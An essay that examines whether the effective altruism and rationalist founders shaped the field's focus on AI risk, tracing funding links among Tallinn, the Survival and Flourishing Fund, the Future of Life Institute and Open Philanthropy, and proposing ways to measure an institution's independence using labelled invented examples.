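# Funding ties and the test of founder effects on AI risk priorities

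## The founder-effect question and how funding obscures the answer

Existential risks are threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The ones usually cited are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. A small field of institutes, charities and donors works on these risks, and a large part of it ranks AI first. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023) notes that 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, has had AI and existential risk at the top of its list of pressing problems since 2016.

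Critics suspect that this ranking owes a good deal to who started the field. In genetics, a founder effect occurs when a few settlers pass on the genes they happened to carry to a whole population. In a research field, a founder effect is a lasting influence of the first members on its priorities, beyond what the arguments and evidence would have produced. This condition makes the claim hard to test, because early members can also shape a field by spotting a real danger and persuading others with good arguments, which is not a founder effect.

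An obvious check is to see which risks institutions founded by other people prioritize. Many of those institutions, however, have taken money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn; the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology; or Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. All three belong to the movement whose influence the check is meant to measure. This creates funding entanglement, in which institutions that look independent draw on the same or linked donors.

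### Who the founders were

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff begin the story in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. Its staff came to think that such a system might wipe people out, and from 2005 the institute worked on preventing that. Yudkowsky also wrote a long series of posts on reasoning, morality and AI, which led to the blog LessWrong and a community whose members call themselves rationalists. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013, according to its own timeline.

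The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. He and Yudkowsky both came out of transhumanism, a movement that welcomes a "post-human" future. AI was not FHI's main focus at first. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that the ethics of human enhancement was a major focus in the early years, and that AI was one of several topics at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. FHI turned toward AI in 2011, while Bostrom was writing a book on existential risk. The book's AI chapter kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The university closed FHI in April 2024.

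Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, grew out of two 2007 charity projects, GiveWell in New York and Giving What We Can in Oxford. Toby Ord was a researcher at FHI when he thought of Giving What We Can, and Gleiberman adds that Bostrom helped make its first logo. A GiveWell project backed by Moskovitz and Tuna later became Open Philanthropy. The EA and rationalist lineage consists of the institutions that descend from these circles through founders, staff, money or ideas.

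### The claim and its rival

Gleiberman makes the critics' historical case in the most detail, drawing on four years of reading the movement's forums as a non-participant and an analysis of 4,836 documents. In this account, effective altruism publicly focused on global poverty from the beginning while its core pursued the agenda of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and a small founding group kept control of the priorities partly through its influence over funding. The documents are good evidence that concern about AI came early, but weaker evidence that it came for bad reasons. One of them is a 2012 remark by William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, that newcomers arrive worried about poverty or animals and "often are convinced by the arguments for existential risk mitigation". A critic can read this as describing a recruitment funnel, and a defender as describing people who changed their minds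 because of an argument.

Other critics attack the ideas themselves. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) summarises their case that AI worries elites because it is one of the few things that could hurt them, and that the whole agenda descends from a bundle of ideologies that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. DAIR, the Distributed AI Research Institute, hosts a paper tracing the framework behind much of the drive to build AGI to Anglo-American eugenics. This mostly challenges the agenda's legitimacy, and an idea with ugly origins can still be right. Origins matter to the founder-effect question in a narrower way. If most of the people who rank AI as the top priority learned to do so from the same few teachers, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of separate judgements would be.

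A position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch makes the complaint about money explicit. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that effective altruism and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions) get outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. Loi and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among the influential bodies in AI policy.

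The rival claim is that AI deserves its priority on the merits, and that the founders noticed first. The best recent testimony for this comes from Matthews (2026), a former skeptic. *the ai people have been right a lot* describes how Matthews went to an effective altruism conference as a journalist in 2015, found it full of talk about AI, and wrote an article warning of a possible wrong turn. Matthews now calls that judgement obviously mistaken. It rested partly on the reasoning that if the danger were real, computer scientists, insurers and banks would be reacting to it, rather than only a small community. Matthews now thinks those institutions were worse at prediction than they looked.

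As Matthews acknowledges, this supports only part of the rival claim. The 2015 crowd was right to be open to the idea that AI would matter enormously and improve fast. That doesn't settle whether it was right about how AI compares with pandemics or nuclear war, which its members disagreed about then and still do. Matthews also mentions working for Open Philanthropy under its new name, so even this testimony comes from someone with a funding tie.

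A commenter on Matthews's essay doubted that the founders made much difference. *2001*, *Terminator* and *The Matrix* spread the idea of dangerous machine minds decades ago, and the Pope and the United Nations might have issued their warnings about AI anyway once language models improved. If so, both the critics and the admirers overrate the founders.

### The simple test

The comparison covers a set of institutions that study existential or global catastrophic risks. An institution's AI share is the fraction of its output, staff time or spending that goes to risks from AI. The difference between the two groups is the average AI share of institutions founded inside the lineage minus the average for those founded outside it.

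If the founder effect is strong, the gap between insiders' and outsiders' priorities should be wide and lasting, because people who met the same evidence without the same founders would have divided their effort differently. If AI ranks first on the merits, outsiders who are free to choose among the risks should reach roughly the same priorities as insiders, and the gap should be small or shrinking.

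Even without funding ties, the test would need a carefully chosen outside group, made up of institutions with different founders rather than people who study different subjects. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, either AI safety or AI ethics. The ethics camp can't serve as the outside group because its members have already chosen to study something other than extreme risk, so a gap in priorities would appear whatever the founders of AI safety had done.

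Founder effects can also shape outsiders' priorities. An institute set up by arms-control experts may keep working on warheads out of habit, which would keep its AI share low. A gap at one date proves little, since Matthews's account, in which insiders saw the risk early and everyone else saw it late, also predicts a wide gap in 2015. The merits view has more trouble explaining a gap that stays wide as the evidence comes in. Unfortunately, the donors' money also grew during the years when outsiders might have caught up. Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's grants in this area at $330 million by 2023, from a programme that began in 2016.

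### Four ways money can enter

Strictly, a confounder is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, though people tend to use the word for every distortion from funding. Here the supposed cause is having founders from the lineage, and the outcome is the AI share. A donor already convinced about AI might pay for a new institute, recruit people from the lineage to start it, and expect AI research in return. The donor would then have caused both the choice of founders and the high AI share, and the founders may have added nothing. An analyst should adjust for this confounding, for instance by comparing institutions that began with similar backers.

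Often the order is different. Founders with a name for work on AI attract donors who care about AI, the grants pay for more researchers, and the AI share goes up. The money is then a mediator, a step through which a cause produces its effect. Comparing only institutions with equal grants blocks that step and removes part of the very influence that the analyst set out to measure. A little algebra makes the loss visible. Let L be 1 for a lineage institution and 0 for any other, M the grant money it gets, and A its AI share, and suppose the relations are straight lines:

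M = d + eL

A = a + bL + cM

Substituting the first equation into the second gives A = (a + cd) + (b + ce)L. The founders' full effect is b + ce, where b is their direct influence and ce is their influence through the money they attract. Holding M fixed leaves only b. If the founders worked mainly through fundraising, b could be close to zero, and the adjusted comparison would show almost no founder effect even if the full effect was large.

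Grants to outsiders cause another problem, contamination. In a drug trial, this happens when some of the untreated patients get the drug, which makes the two groups look more alike than they should. Similarly, if grants push outside institutions towards AI, the gap between insiders and outsiders shrinks, and the outsiders' interest in AI looks like independent confirmation, making the merits view seem better supported than it is.

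Under selection by funders, the AI work leads to the grants, because donors look for institutions that already share their priorities. An outsider with such a grant reached its priorities without the money. Excluding these grantees from the sample removes the outsiders who were most convinced about AI and widens the gap for no good reason.

FHI, though itself a lineage institution, shows how selection and mediation can occur together. Donors selected it for its priorities, and their money then let it act on them more fully. By Sandberg's account, the turn to AI began in January 2011. FHI researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Both donors came after the turn, so neither can have caused it. But Sandberg also describes the early institute as so short of money that it took on less relevant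 projects "just to pay the bills", until large unrestricted grants removed the need. A programme on AI governance, launched in 2017, grew into FHI's biggest team, although the institute also set up a biosafety team in the same period of growth.

Another common cause, this one non-financial, may be the strength of the case for AI risk. If the case is strong, or has become stronger, that would move both donors and researchers. According to Campos and Schiff, Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants for AI policy after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while the public, politicians and eminent computer scientists became concerned about AI risk. An outside institute that won an AI grant in 2023 and did more AI work that year may have been responding to the same events as its donor. Grants and the share of work devoted to AI would then rise together even if the grants had no effect.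 An analyst cannot control for the strength of the case, because the two sides disagree about how strong it is.

### An invented example

The figures below are made up. They describe twenty institutions, ten from the lineage and ten outsiders, half of which have grants from the three funders.

| Group (invented) | Number | Average AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage institutions | 10 | 60% |
| Outsiders with grants | 5 | 50% |
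| Outsiders without grants | 5 | 20% |

The ten outsiders average 35%, so the raw gap is 25 percentage points. An analyst worried about contamination will drop the five with grants and compare 60% with 20%, a gap of 40 points.

The data fit two explanations that give different answers. If the grants raised the five recipients from 20% to 50%, all ten outsiders would have averaged 20% without the money, and the right answer is 40. If the donors chose institutions that were already at 50%, the outsiders would have averaged 35% even without the grants, and the right answer is 25.

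A mixture of explanations also fits the data. If the grants caused a fraction f of the 30-point difference between the two kinds of outsider, then without grants the recipients would have averaged 50 − 30f, all ten outsiders would have averaged 35 − 15f, and the gap would have been 25 + 15f. If f is one half, the gap is 32.5 points. That is still only a gap between groups, and a founder effect might explain all or part of it.

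Averages from a single year are not enough to determine f. Each outsider's work before its first grant provides direct evidence. If an institute was already at 50% before the grant, that suggests a low f, while a rise from 20% after the grant suggests a high f, unless something else that year, such as the release of ChatGPT, caused the rise.

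## Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy as linked funders

An institute's work before its first grant is useful evidence only if an analyst can find out when that grant came and who funded it. This can take some work with these three funders because they have given money to one another and funded the same projects, and much of their money reaches recipients under another charity's name.

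### Where the money comes from

Tallinn became wealthy through Skype and later investments, and has given away part of his wealth in cryptocurrency. For example, Fortune (2020) found in British company filings that Faculty, a London AI company, received 350 Ether from him in January 2018 and 50 Bitcoins in March 2020, worth about $750,000 in total at the time. Tallinn's investment company also owned just under 9% of Faculty's shares.

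Tallinn became concerned about AI after reading posts by Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, on the blog Overcoming Bias. The argument that persuaded him was recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI able to improve its own design might soon be beyond anyone's power to switch off. By 2018 Tallinn had been funding work on existential risk for about ten years, generally giving people seed money first and adding more if they stayed and did well. If the critics are right about the founders, this money is one of the main ways the founders' influence spread.

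In 2020 Tallinn pledged five years of donations, with minimum amounts tied to the price of Ether. Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, puts the minimum for 2024 at $42 million, or 20,000 times that year's lowest price of $2,100. His grants came to $51 million. Some of the variation in his giving may therefore be unrelated to the case for AI risk. That could help an analyst separate the effect of money from the effect of events like the release of ChatGPT, although giving more than the minimum weakens the link between his donations and Ether's price.

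Much of the money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a "virtual fund" that collects and evaluates applications while donors pay for the grants. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports researchers in the field. Tallinn had given BERI that money. Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, co-founded BERI and then set up SFF with Tallinn's backing.

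Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) money goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classified the 89 organizations in that year's round by the work described on their websites. It estimated that $29.4 million of $34.2 million, or 86%, went to AI, compared with $2.6 million for biosecurity and less than $0.2 million for other catastrophic risks. The AI figure ranges from $28.2 million to $30.6 million depending on how mixed cases are counted. The analysis also gives the impression, without a count, that earlier rounds spread money more widely and gave more to work on nuclear risk. The 2026 main round came to $63.64 million, more than double the upper end of SFF's estimate. SFF also planned separate 2026 rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, at $2 million to $4 million each.

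Tallinn is also a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), as FLI's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021) confirms. He started it in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. But the best-known gifts to FLI came from other people. In January 2015 Elon Musk, who had publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the summer before, gave $10 million for AI safety research. FLI awarded the money through a competition, with outside experts reviewing the proposals. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, donated cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. FLI has since spent money on its own campaigns as well as on grants. Most of this work concerns AI, though in 2023 it also awarded about $4 million for research on the effects of nuclear war.

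Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Tuna finance Open Philanthropy mostly through their foundation, Good Ventures, which pays for grants that Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend. Most grants start from the staff's own research rather than an application. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, estimates that the organization gave $400 million for AI safety in 2025, in 226 public grants. Campos and Schiff had counted $330 million for all the years to 2023. Open Philanthropy's total giving in 2025 was reportedly around $1 billion, so about 40% went to AI safety. This share isn't comparable with SFF's 86%, because the total includes global health and animal welfare as well as biosecurity, its other large programme on catastrophic risk. The bulletin forecasts about $1 billion for AI safety alone in 2026.

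### What the grant tables show

Open Philanthropy lists six grants to FLI, totalling $1.912 million. The largest, $1.186 million for AI risk, helped fund the same 2015 competition as Musk's gift, before Open Philanthropy had a regular AI programme. The other five were for general support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists another $640,000 for FLI in 2019 and 2020, all but $10,000 of it from Tallinn or SFF's account. Both sets of grants stop in 2020, the year before Buterin's gift.

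After that, FLI appears as a donor. It co-funded four grants with Tallinn in the second half of 2023. In 2024 it put $1 million into a funding round for computer chips with built-in limits on their use, to which Tallinn also contributed.

| Donors | Recipients | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | FLI | 2015–2020 | $1.91 million |
| Tallinn and SFF's account | FLI | 2019–2020 | $0.63 million |
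| FLI and Tallinn | Four shared grants | 2023 | $1.55 million and $0.25 million |
| Moskovitz and Tallinn | 70 shared grants | 2026 | $29.0 million and $14.6 million |

The 2026 grants matter most because of their size. Of the 115 grants in the table, 70 list both Tallinn and Moskovitz as funders. Moskovitz's share is nearly half the round, and Tallinn's share of the joint grants would be $4.5 million larger if conditional pledges were included. The two funders' shares are often very unequal. For example, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, got $9,000 from Tallinn and $306,000 from Moskovitz.

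The table lists Moskovitz rather than Coefficient Giving, so it doesn't prove that the two organizations now judge grants together. It does show that Tallinn and Moskovitz both gave money on advice from the same process. If an institute lists them as separate supporters in 2026, a single set of evaluators may have recommended it to both.

### How the S-process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its grantmaking method the S-process, short for "simulation process". To be sure of a place in a round, applicants need a small early payment called a speculation grant. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the people who approve these grants. Tallinn also has much influence over who evaluates the applications. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes twelve evaluators, called recommenders, with six in the Main Track, three in a Freedom Track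 concerned with concentrations of power, and three in a Fairness Track concerned with people whom AI might leave behind.

Each recommender gives every application a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The main inputs are the value of the first dollar and the amount at which more money stops being useful. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves. The donor then draws a similar curve for each recommender, showing the value of letting that recommender direct the next dollar.

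The software deals out the money in slices of $1,000. Each slice goes to the recommender whom the donor values most at that point, and then to the application which that recommender values most, given what it already has. Suppose a donor's value for recommender A starts at 10 and falls in a straight line to 0 at $100,000, while the value for recommender B starts at 8 and reaches 0 at the same amount. If a and b are the thousands of dollars that each directs, the slices even out when

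10 − 0.1a = 8 − 0.08b

If the donor has $110,000 to give, a + b = 110, so A directs $60,000 and B directs $50,000. Each recommender's share then splits among applications in the same way. The donor can still adjust the amounts at the end.

This rule doesn't require the recommenders to agree, so one enthusiast can win a large grant for an applicant whom the others would barely fund. The groups can also differ widely, as in 2025, when $1.561 million of MIRI's $1.607 million award came from the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the Main Track. Two of the Main Track's recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI, so their scores can account for very little of the award.

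The S-process brings in more opinions than a single donor would have, but many of them come from the lineage. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, and the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander. The Fairness Track has drawn on researchers who study AI's effects on society, such as Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face. In 2025 the Fairness and Freedom Tracks each had a planned budget of $2 million to $4 million, but the Fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million while the Freedom Track directed $13.99 million. Tallinn's curves for the recommenders or the recommenders' curves for the applicants could explain the difference.

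According to a copy of SFF's site on the Longterm Wiki, SFF makes some grants outside this process, through an Initiative Committee that doesn't wait for applications. The committee consists of Tallinn, SFF advisers and two to five anonymous voters. SFF's table lists about $16.6 million in grants from the committee in 2024, including $4 million for Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

### How intermediaries hide the donor

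A charity's accounts usually list the sender of a donation, who may not be the person who decided to give it. SFF, for example, keeps a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The donor to such a fund gives money to a public charity and later recommends where it should go, but the charity legally makes the grant. A recipient may therefore record the foundation as its donor, and the foundation also handles money for many people with no connection to Tallinn.

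Fiscal sponsors, charities that receive money on behalf of projects, create a similar problem. SFF's table has a separate column for the "receiving charity". Tallinn's grants to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank listed as Alpenglow Group in 2021 and 2022, went through the Centre for Effective Altruism in those years and through Founders Pledge, another charity, from 2023. Someone using only the think tank's accounts could miss Tallinn's grants, as well as the $769,000 that FLI gave it through Founders Pledge in 2023.

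Regranting funds link the funders more closely because they pool the money before passing it on. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, typically $5,000 to $200,000, to individuals and new projects. SFF's table lists $2.78 million from Tallinn to this fund between 2021 and 2023. Open Philanthropy also supplied a substantial part of the fund's budget, and for a time the fund's chair also worked at Open Philanthropy. In 2023 the fund and Open Philanthropy agreed to separate the roles, and Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. A researcher with a grant from the fund that year may have received money from both Tallinn and Moskovitz without either name appearing in the paperwork.

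A grant programme with its own name and evaluators can also look like a new donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $21.29 million for the second round of 2023, including $9.62 million organized by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. The fund says Tallinn was the largest donor to both. The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes a successor, Lightcone Commons, which launched in 2026, uses the S-process and has initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. Tallinn's money could reach a Lightcone Commons grantee directly or through the Long-Term Future Fund.

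AI companies have also contributed to some of these funds. The Frontier Model Forum is the industry body of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a research fund of more than $10 million, to which Tallinn, the four companies and several foundations contributed.

Funding is usually easier to trace from the donor's side, since SFF and Open Philanthropy publish many of their grants. But even a complete list of gifts to a pooled fund can't show whose dollars paid for a particular project. In 2015, FHI researchers won $1.8 million from the FLI competition that Musk and Open Philanthropy had both financed. Open Philanthropy therefore had a financial connection to FHI before it gave the institute any money directly.

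### Why they fund AI and want other donors

Tallinn favours AI partly because of how it compares with other risks. In 2018 Tallinn described synthetic biology as a close rival to AI in urgency, because it is cheap and easy to use for destruction. Tallinn distinguished the two because people can use intelligence to control biology, but it isn't clear that they can use it to control something more intelligent than they are. Tallinn also thought the human economy might not survive human-level AI, which made saving money for later rather pointless.

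Some Open Philanthropy staff brought views from the lineage with them. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI before working on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, has believed since 2010 that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, though he is less certain after allowing for other people's views. This belief is a sincere reason to fund AI work, and it is also the kind of inherited view that critics have in mind.

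Both Tallinn and Open Philanthropy say they want more donors. Tallinn complained that money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was getting "ridiculously contested", and introduced matching pledges to push applicants to raise funds elsewhere. Each pledge matches outside donations at a set rate, from 50 cents to $3 per dollar, up to a limit. Matching pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.33 million in SFF's 2025 recommendations. SFF wants them to make grantees more independent and the funding landscape more diverse. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), SFF also published recommendations beyond what Tallinn would pay for, in the hope that other donors would fund them.

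These measures may well make grantees' finances more secure. They help less with comparing priorities, because a matching offer steers outside money towards institutions that SFF has already picked. A new donor who gives because of the match, or chooses from SFF's list, is partly repeating SFF's judgement.

### Anthropic shares and the next donors

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Tallinn has accepted that it is fair to criticize people who worry about AI but invest in it, though he argues that the technology would have come at much the same speed without the money. His rough policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety, and he has described Moskovitz and FLI as doing something similar. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined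 the company in 2025.

These stakes could make an investor either less or more likely to support work on AI risk. An investor might want less alarm about AI because alarm can bring regulation. But safety research may also help a company that markets itself as careful, and an AI boom gives investors more money to fund that research. Donations to AI work could then grow with the industry even if nobody's opinion of the risks had changed.

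Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, November 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). At that price, a 0.1% stake was worth $1.75 billion, about 34 times what Tallinn gave away in 2024. The listing makes it much easier for early investors and employees to sell their shares or donate them to charity. Insiders usually have to wait some months before selling, so most of the effect on giving should come in 2027 or later.

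All of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety or how soon. A fundraising guide advertised alongside *Manifund 2025 Regrants* (2025) includes a speculative estimate that $37 billion or more from Anthropic and OpenAI "could be in play" within a year.

Other donors were already expanding by the summer of 2026. Based on figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving supplied around 70% of the AI safety money in 2025 and would supply a little over half in 2026, though the figures count some grants twice. Much of the expected growth comes from the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Longview has received grants from Tallinn through SFF.

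The same fundraising guide advises charities to win over the evaluators whom staff at the AI companies already trust. If the new donors rely on those evaluators, an institute could soon have a dozen wealthy supporters who all chose it on the recommendation of the same few people.

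## Defining and measuring an institution's independence

Before using an institute as a check on the field's founders, an analyst needs to establish what it is independent of, and to what degree. The relevant independence here is from the EA and rationalist lineage. An institute can be independent of that lineage and still rely heavily on a government or a weapons company, which would matter for other questions. Having a dozen supporters protects an institute if one of them leaves, but it is a weak sign that the institute sets its own priorities if those supporters all rely on the same few evaluators.

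### Five kinds of connection

An institute can be tied to the lineage through its founders, funding, governance, staff careers or intellectual sources. Each kind of tie has its own records, all of which have gaps.

| Dimension | What ties an institute to the lineage | Main records | What the records miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | People from the lineage started it or picked its first director | Incorporation papers, launch announcements, archived websites | Informal advisers who shaped the plan |
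| Money | Income from the three funders, direct or indirect | Accounts, tax returns, donors' grant lists | Donors behind pooled funds |
| Governance | People from the lineage sit on the board or can appoint its members | Company and charity registers, bylaws | Conditions in private grant agreements |
| Staff careers | Researchers come from lineage organizations or leave for them | CVs, old staff pages, lists of fellows | Hopes of a future job |
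| Intellectual sources | Its view of the risks rests on the lineage's arguments and estimates | Citations, co-authors, reading lists | Ideas that people absorbed and never cited |

Funding leaves the most numerical data, but even this can be hard to find. The public copy of a US charity's tax return normally omits donors' names, and an institute inside a university may publish no accounts of its own. The sources of an institute's ideas are the hardest to measure. Citation counts don't distinguish researchers who cite *Superintelligence* to attack it from those who accept it. Measuring intellectual independence requires reading the institute's work to find out whether it made its own estimate of the danger from AI or took one from elsewhere.

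A yes-or-no label loses most of this information. Suppose arms-control experts founded one institute, which now gets 60% of its income from Open Philanthropy, and a former FHI researcher founded another, which lives on government research grants. Only the first would count as independent if the label depended on founders, and only the second if it depended on funding. If the label required independence on all five dimensions, neither would qualify, and perhaps nearly every institute in the field would fail too.

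Adding the five dimensions into a single score would mix founders, the supposed cause, with money and other routes their influence may take. Researchers who found a link between the score and the AI share could not tell which of these was responsible.

The strictest definition would also bias the test toward finding a founder effect. Suppose an outside institute reads Bostrom, checks the argument, finds it sound and moves half its staff to AI. Its papers will cite Bostrom and it will probably hire people who know the subject, so it will fail on two dimensions of independence because the argument persuaded it. The institutes that pass will tend to be those that never took much interest in AI, and their low AI share would look like evidence of a founder effect even if the argument was good.

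It is better to record the five dimensions separately, with dates, and to choose which to adjust for according to the question. An institute's founders and funding at launch are fairly safe to fix in advance, but its staff and citations from ten years later may result from the priorities the analyst wants to explain.

### Exposure share and donor concentration

The exposure share is the fraction of an institution's income that comes from the three funders, directly or through intermediaries. If source 1 supplies a fraction s₁ of the income and a fraction p₁ of that source's own money comes from the three funders, and so on for the other sources, then

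exposure share = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃ + …

For a gift from one of the three funders, p is 1. The following institution is invented.

| Source (invented) | Share of income | Part from the three funders | Contribution to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated trust | 40% | None | 0% |
| Tallinn | 25% | All | 25% |
| Future of Life Institute | 15% | All | 15% |
| Intermediary | 20% | Half, from Open Philanthropy | 10% |

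Direct exposure to Open Philanthropy is 40%. Counting its money that arrives through the intermediary raises the figure to 50%. This assumes that every grant from the intermediary contains the same mix of money, which is only a bookkeeping convention. Exposure would be 60% if Open Philanthropy's money paid for this entire grant and 40% if it paid for none of it. An analyst can still give a range like this when an intermediary doesn't disclose its donors.

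The exposure share traces where money came from, but someone other than the donor may have chosen the recipient. Open Philanthropy supplied half the intermediary's money, but the intermediary's own evaluators picked this institution. Much of FLI's wealth came from Buterin, but its own people decide on the grants. An analyst studying influence over priorities should also list the decision-makers.

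Donor concentration measures how far the income depends on a few sources. A common measure, which economists use for market shares, is the sum of the squared shares. It equals 1 for a single donor and falls towards 0 as the money spreads out. If all four sources are separate, the invented institution has a concentration of

0.40² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.20² = 0.285

If the three funders count as one donor, they supply 50%, the trust supplies 40%, and the rest of the intermediary's money, treated as one more donor, supplies 10%. The sum becomes

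0.40² + 0.50² + 0.10² = 0.42

Dividing 1 by each figure gives the equivalent number of equal-sized donors, about 3.5 in the first case and 2.4 in the second. The right figure for a real institution would probably lie between the two. Tallinn and Moskovitz, for example, are only partly independent of each other, because they share evaluators but often give very different amounts.

An institution can have high funding concentration and low exposure, or the reverse. An institute funded entirely by one government contract has a concentration of 1 and an exposure share of zero. An institute with fifty small, equal grants from funds that the three funders finance has a concentration of 0.02 and an exposure share of 100%. The first institute is more vulnerable to losing a single source of funding, but it is the better outsider for the simple test.

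### Earmarks, replacements and delays

Two institutions with the same exposure share can differ in how freely they can spend the money. Suppose the invented institution has an income of $1 million and spends $450,000 of it, or 45%, on AI, and that Tallinn's $250,000 is a grant earmarked for AI. Excluding the earmarked grant, it spends $200,000 of the remaining $750,000 on AI, or about 27%. The lower figure is a better measure of what its managers choose to fund when they are free to decide.

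Even 27% could be misleading, because managers can move money within a budget. If they had planned to spend $300,000 of their general funds on AI, the grant may have let them shift $100,000 of it to pandemics. The earmark would then have raised total AI spending by only $150,000, and the 27% would understate the managers' own interest in AI. Budgets or plans from before the grant would help show whether this happened.

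An institution is also less dependent on a donor it could easily replace. Useful measures include the size of its reserves, the time left on its grants, and whether a university or government pays its core salaries. A donor who provides 25% of the funding has less leverage over an institute with two years of reserves than over one that is about to run out of money. But if the potential replacements also want work on AI, the institute can risk offending any one donor and still have a strong financial reason to keep working on AI.

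The timing of income can also distort the figures. Suppose an institute with $1 million a year from other sources wins a three-year, $3 million grant from Open Philanthropy. If it books the grant all at once, its exposure share is 75% in the first year and zero in the next two. If it spreads the grant evenly over the three years in which it spends the money, the share is 50% each year. The research may appear later than the spending, because the institute has to hire people and they have to finish their papers. A funder can also influence an institute before giving it any money, if the institute starts an AI project to make its application more attractive. An analyst should therefore compare the AI share over several years before and after a grant, and record the application date if it is public.

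### What tax and audit rules measure

US tax law already tests whether a charity depends on too few donors. Charities that pass count as public charities, and most of those that fail become private foundations, which face stricter rules. According to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, a charity generally needs at least one-third of its support over five years to come from the general public. A charity with between 10% and one-third can also qualify if it shows from the facts and circumstances that it normally gets substantial public or government support.

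The public support test limits how much a single donor can contribute to a charity's public support. According to The Tax Adviser, any part of a donor's gifts above 2% of total support is excluded from public support but still counted in the total. The cap applies to private foundations but not to governments or other publicly supported charities. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Decoding the Public Support Test* lists "nonprofit funding intermediaries" among the sources that count towards the one-third public support threshold.

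Suppose the invented institution's income shares hold for the full five years, the trust is a private foundation, and FLI and the intermediary both qualify as publicly supported. Under this exemption, FLI counts for its full 15% and the intermediary for its full 20%, while the trust and Tallinn count for 2% each. The total is 39%, so the institution passes, although 27 of those 39 points trace back to the three funders. If the unrelated trust had supplied all the money, the institution would have scored 2% and failed, despite having no financial tie to the lineage.

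The test would detect an institute's dependence on direct gifts from one billionaire. It would generally miss that dependence if the money came through a community foundation, and it does not consider whether many donors follow the same adviser.

The test is also slow to reflect a change in funding. Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025), a guide from a nonprofit law firm, explains that a charity that passes for one year keeps its status for the next. Suppose a charity has received $1 million a year from small donors until a single private foundation takes over all its funding. After three years, its five-year public support figure is still 42%, so it passes and keeps its status for the fourth year as well. A very large gift may never enter the calculation. In the Tax Adviser's example, a charity excludes a $100 million donation from both the public portion and the total because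 it is an "unusual grant". EY (2025) describes this exception as generally meant for disinterested donors attracted by the charity's public support. The exception is sensible for a charity that has had a windfall, but it would hide the donor an analyst most wants to see.

Audit rules cover more of the five dimensions. Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, so regulators have had to define independence. The US Securities and Exchange Commission asks whether a reasonable investor who knew the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement. Its rules forbid an audit firm from owning shares in a client, make the lead partner step down after five years, and make members of the audit team wait a year before taking a senior financial job with the client. The international ethics code for accountants requires a firm to tell a listed client's board and arrange an outside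 review if that client pays more than 15% of the firm's total fees for two years in a row.

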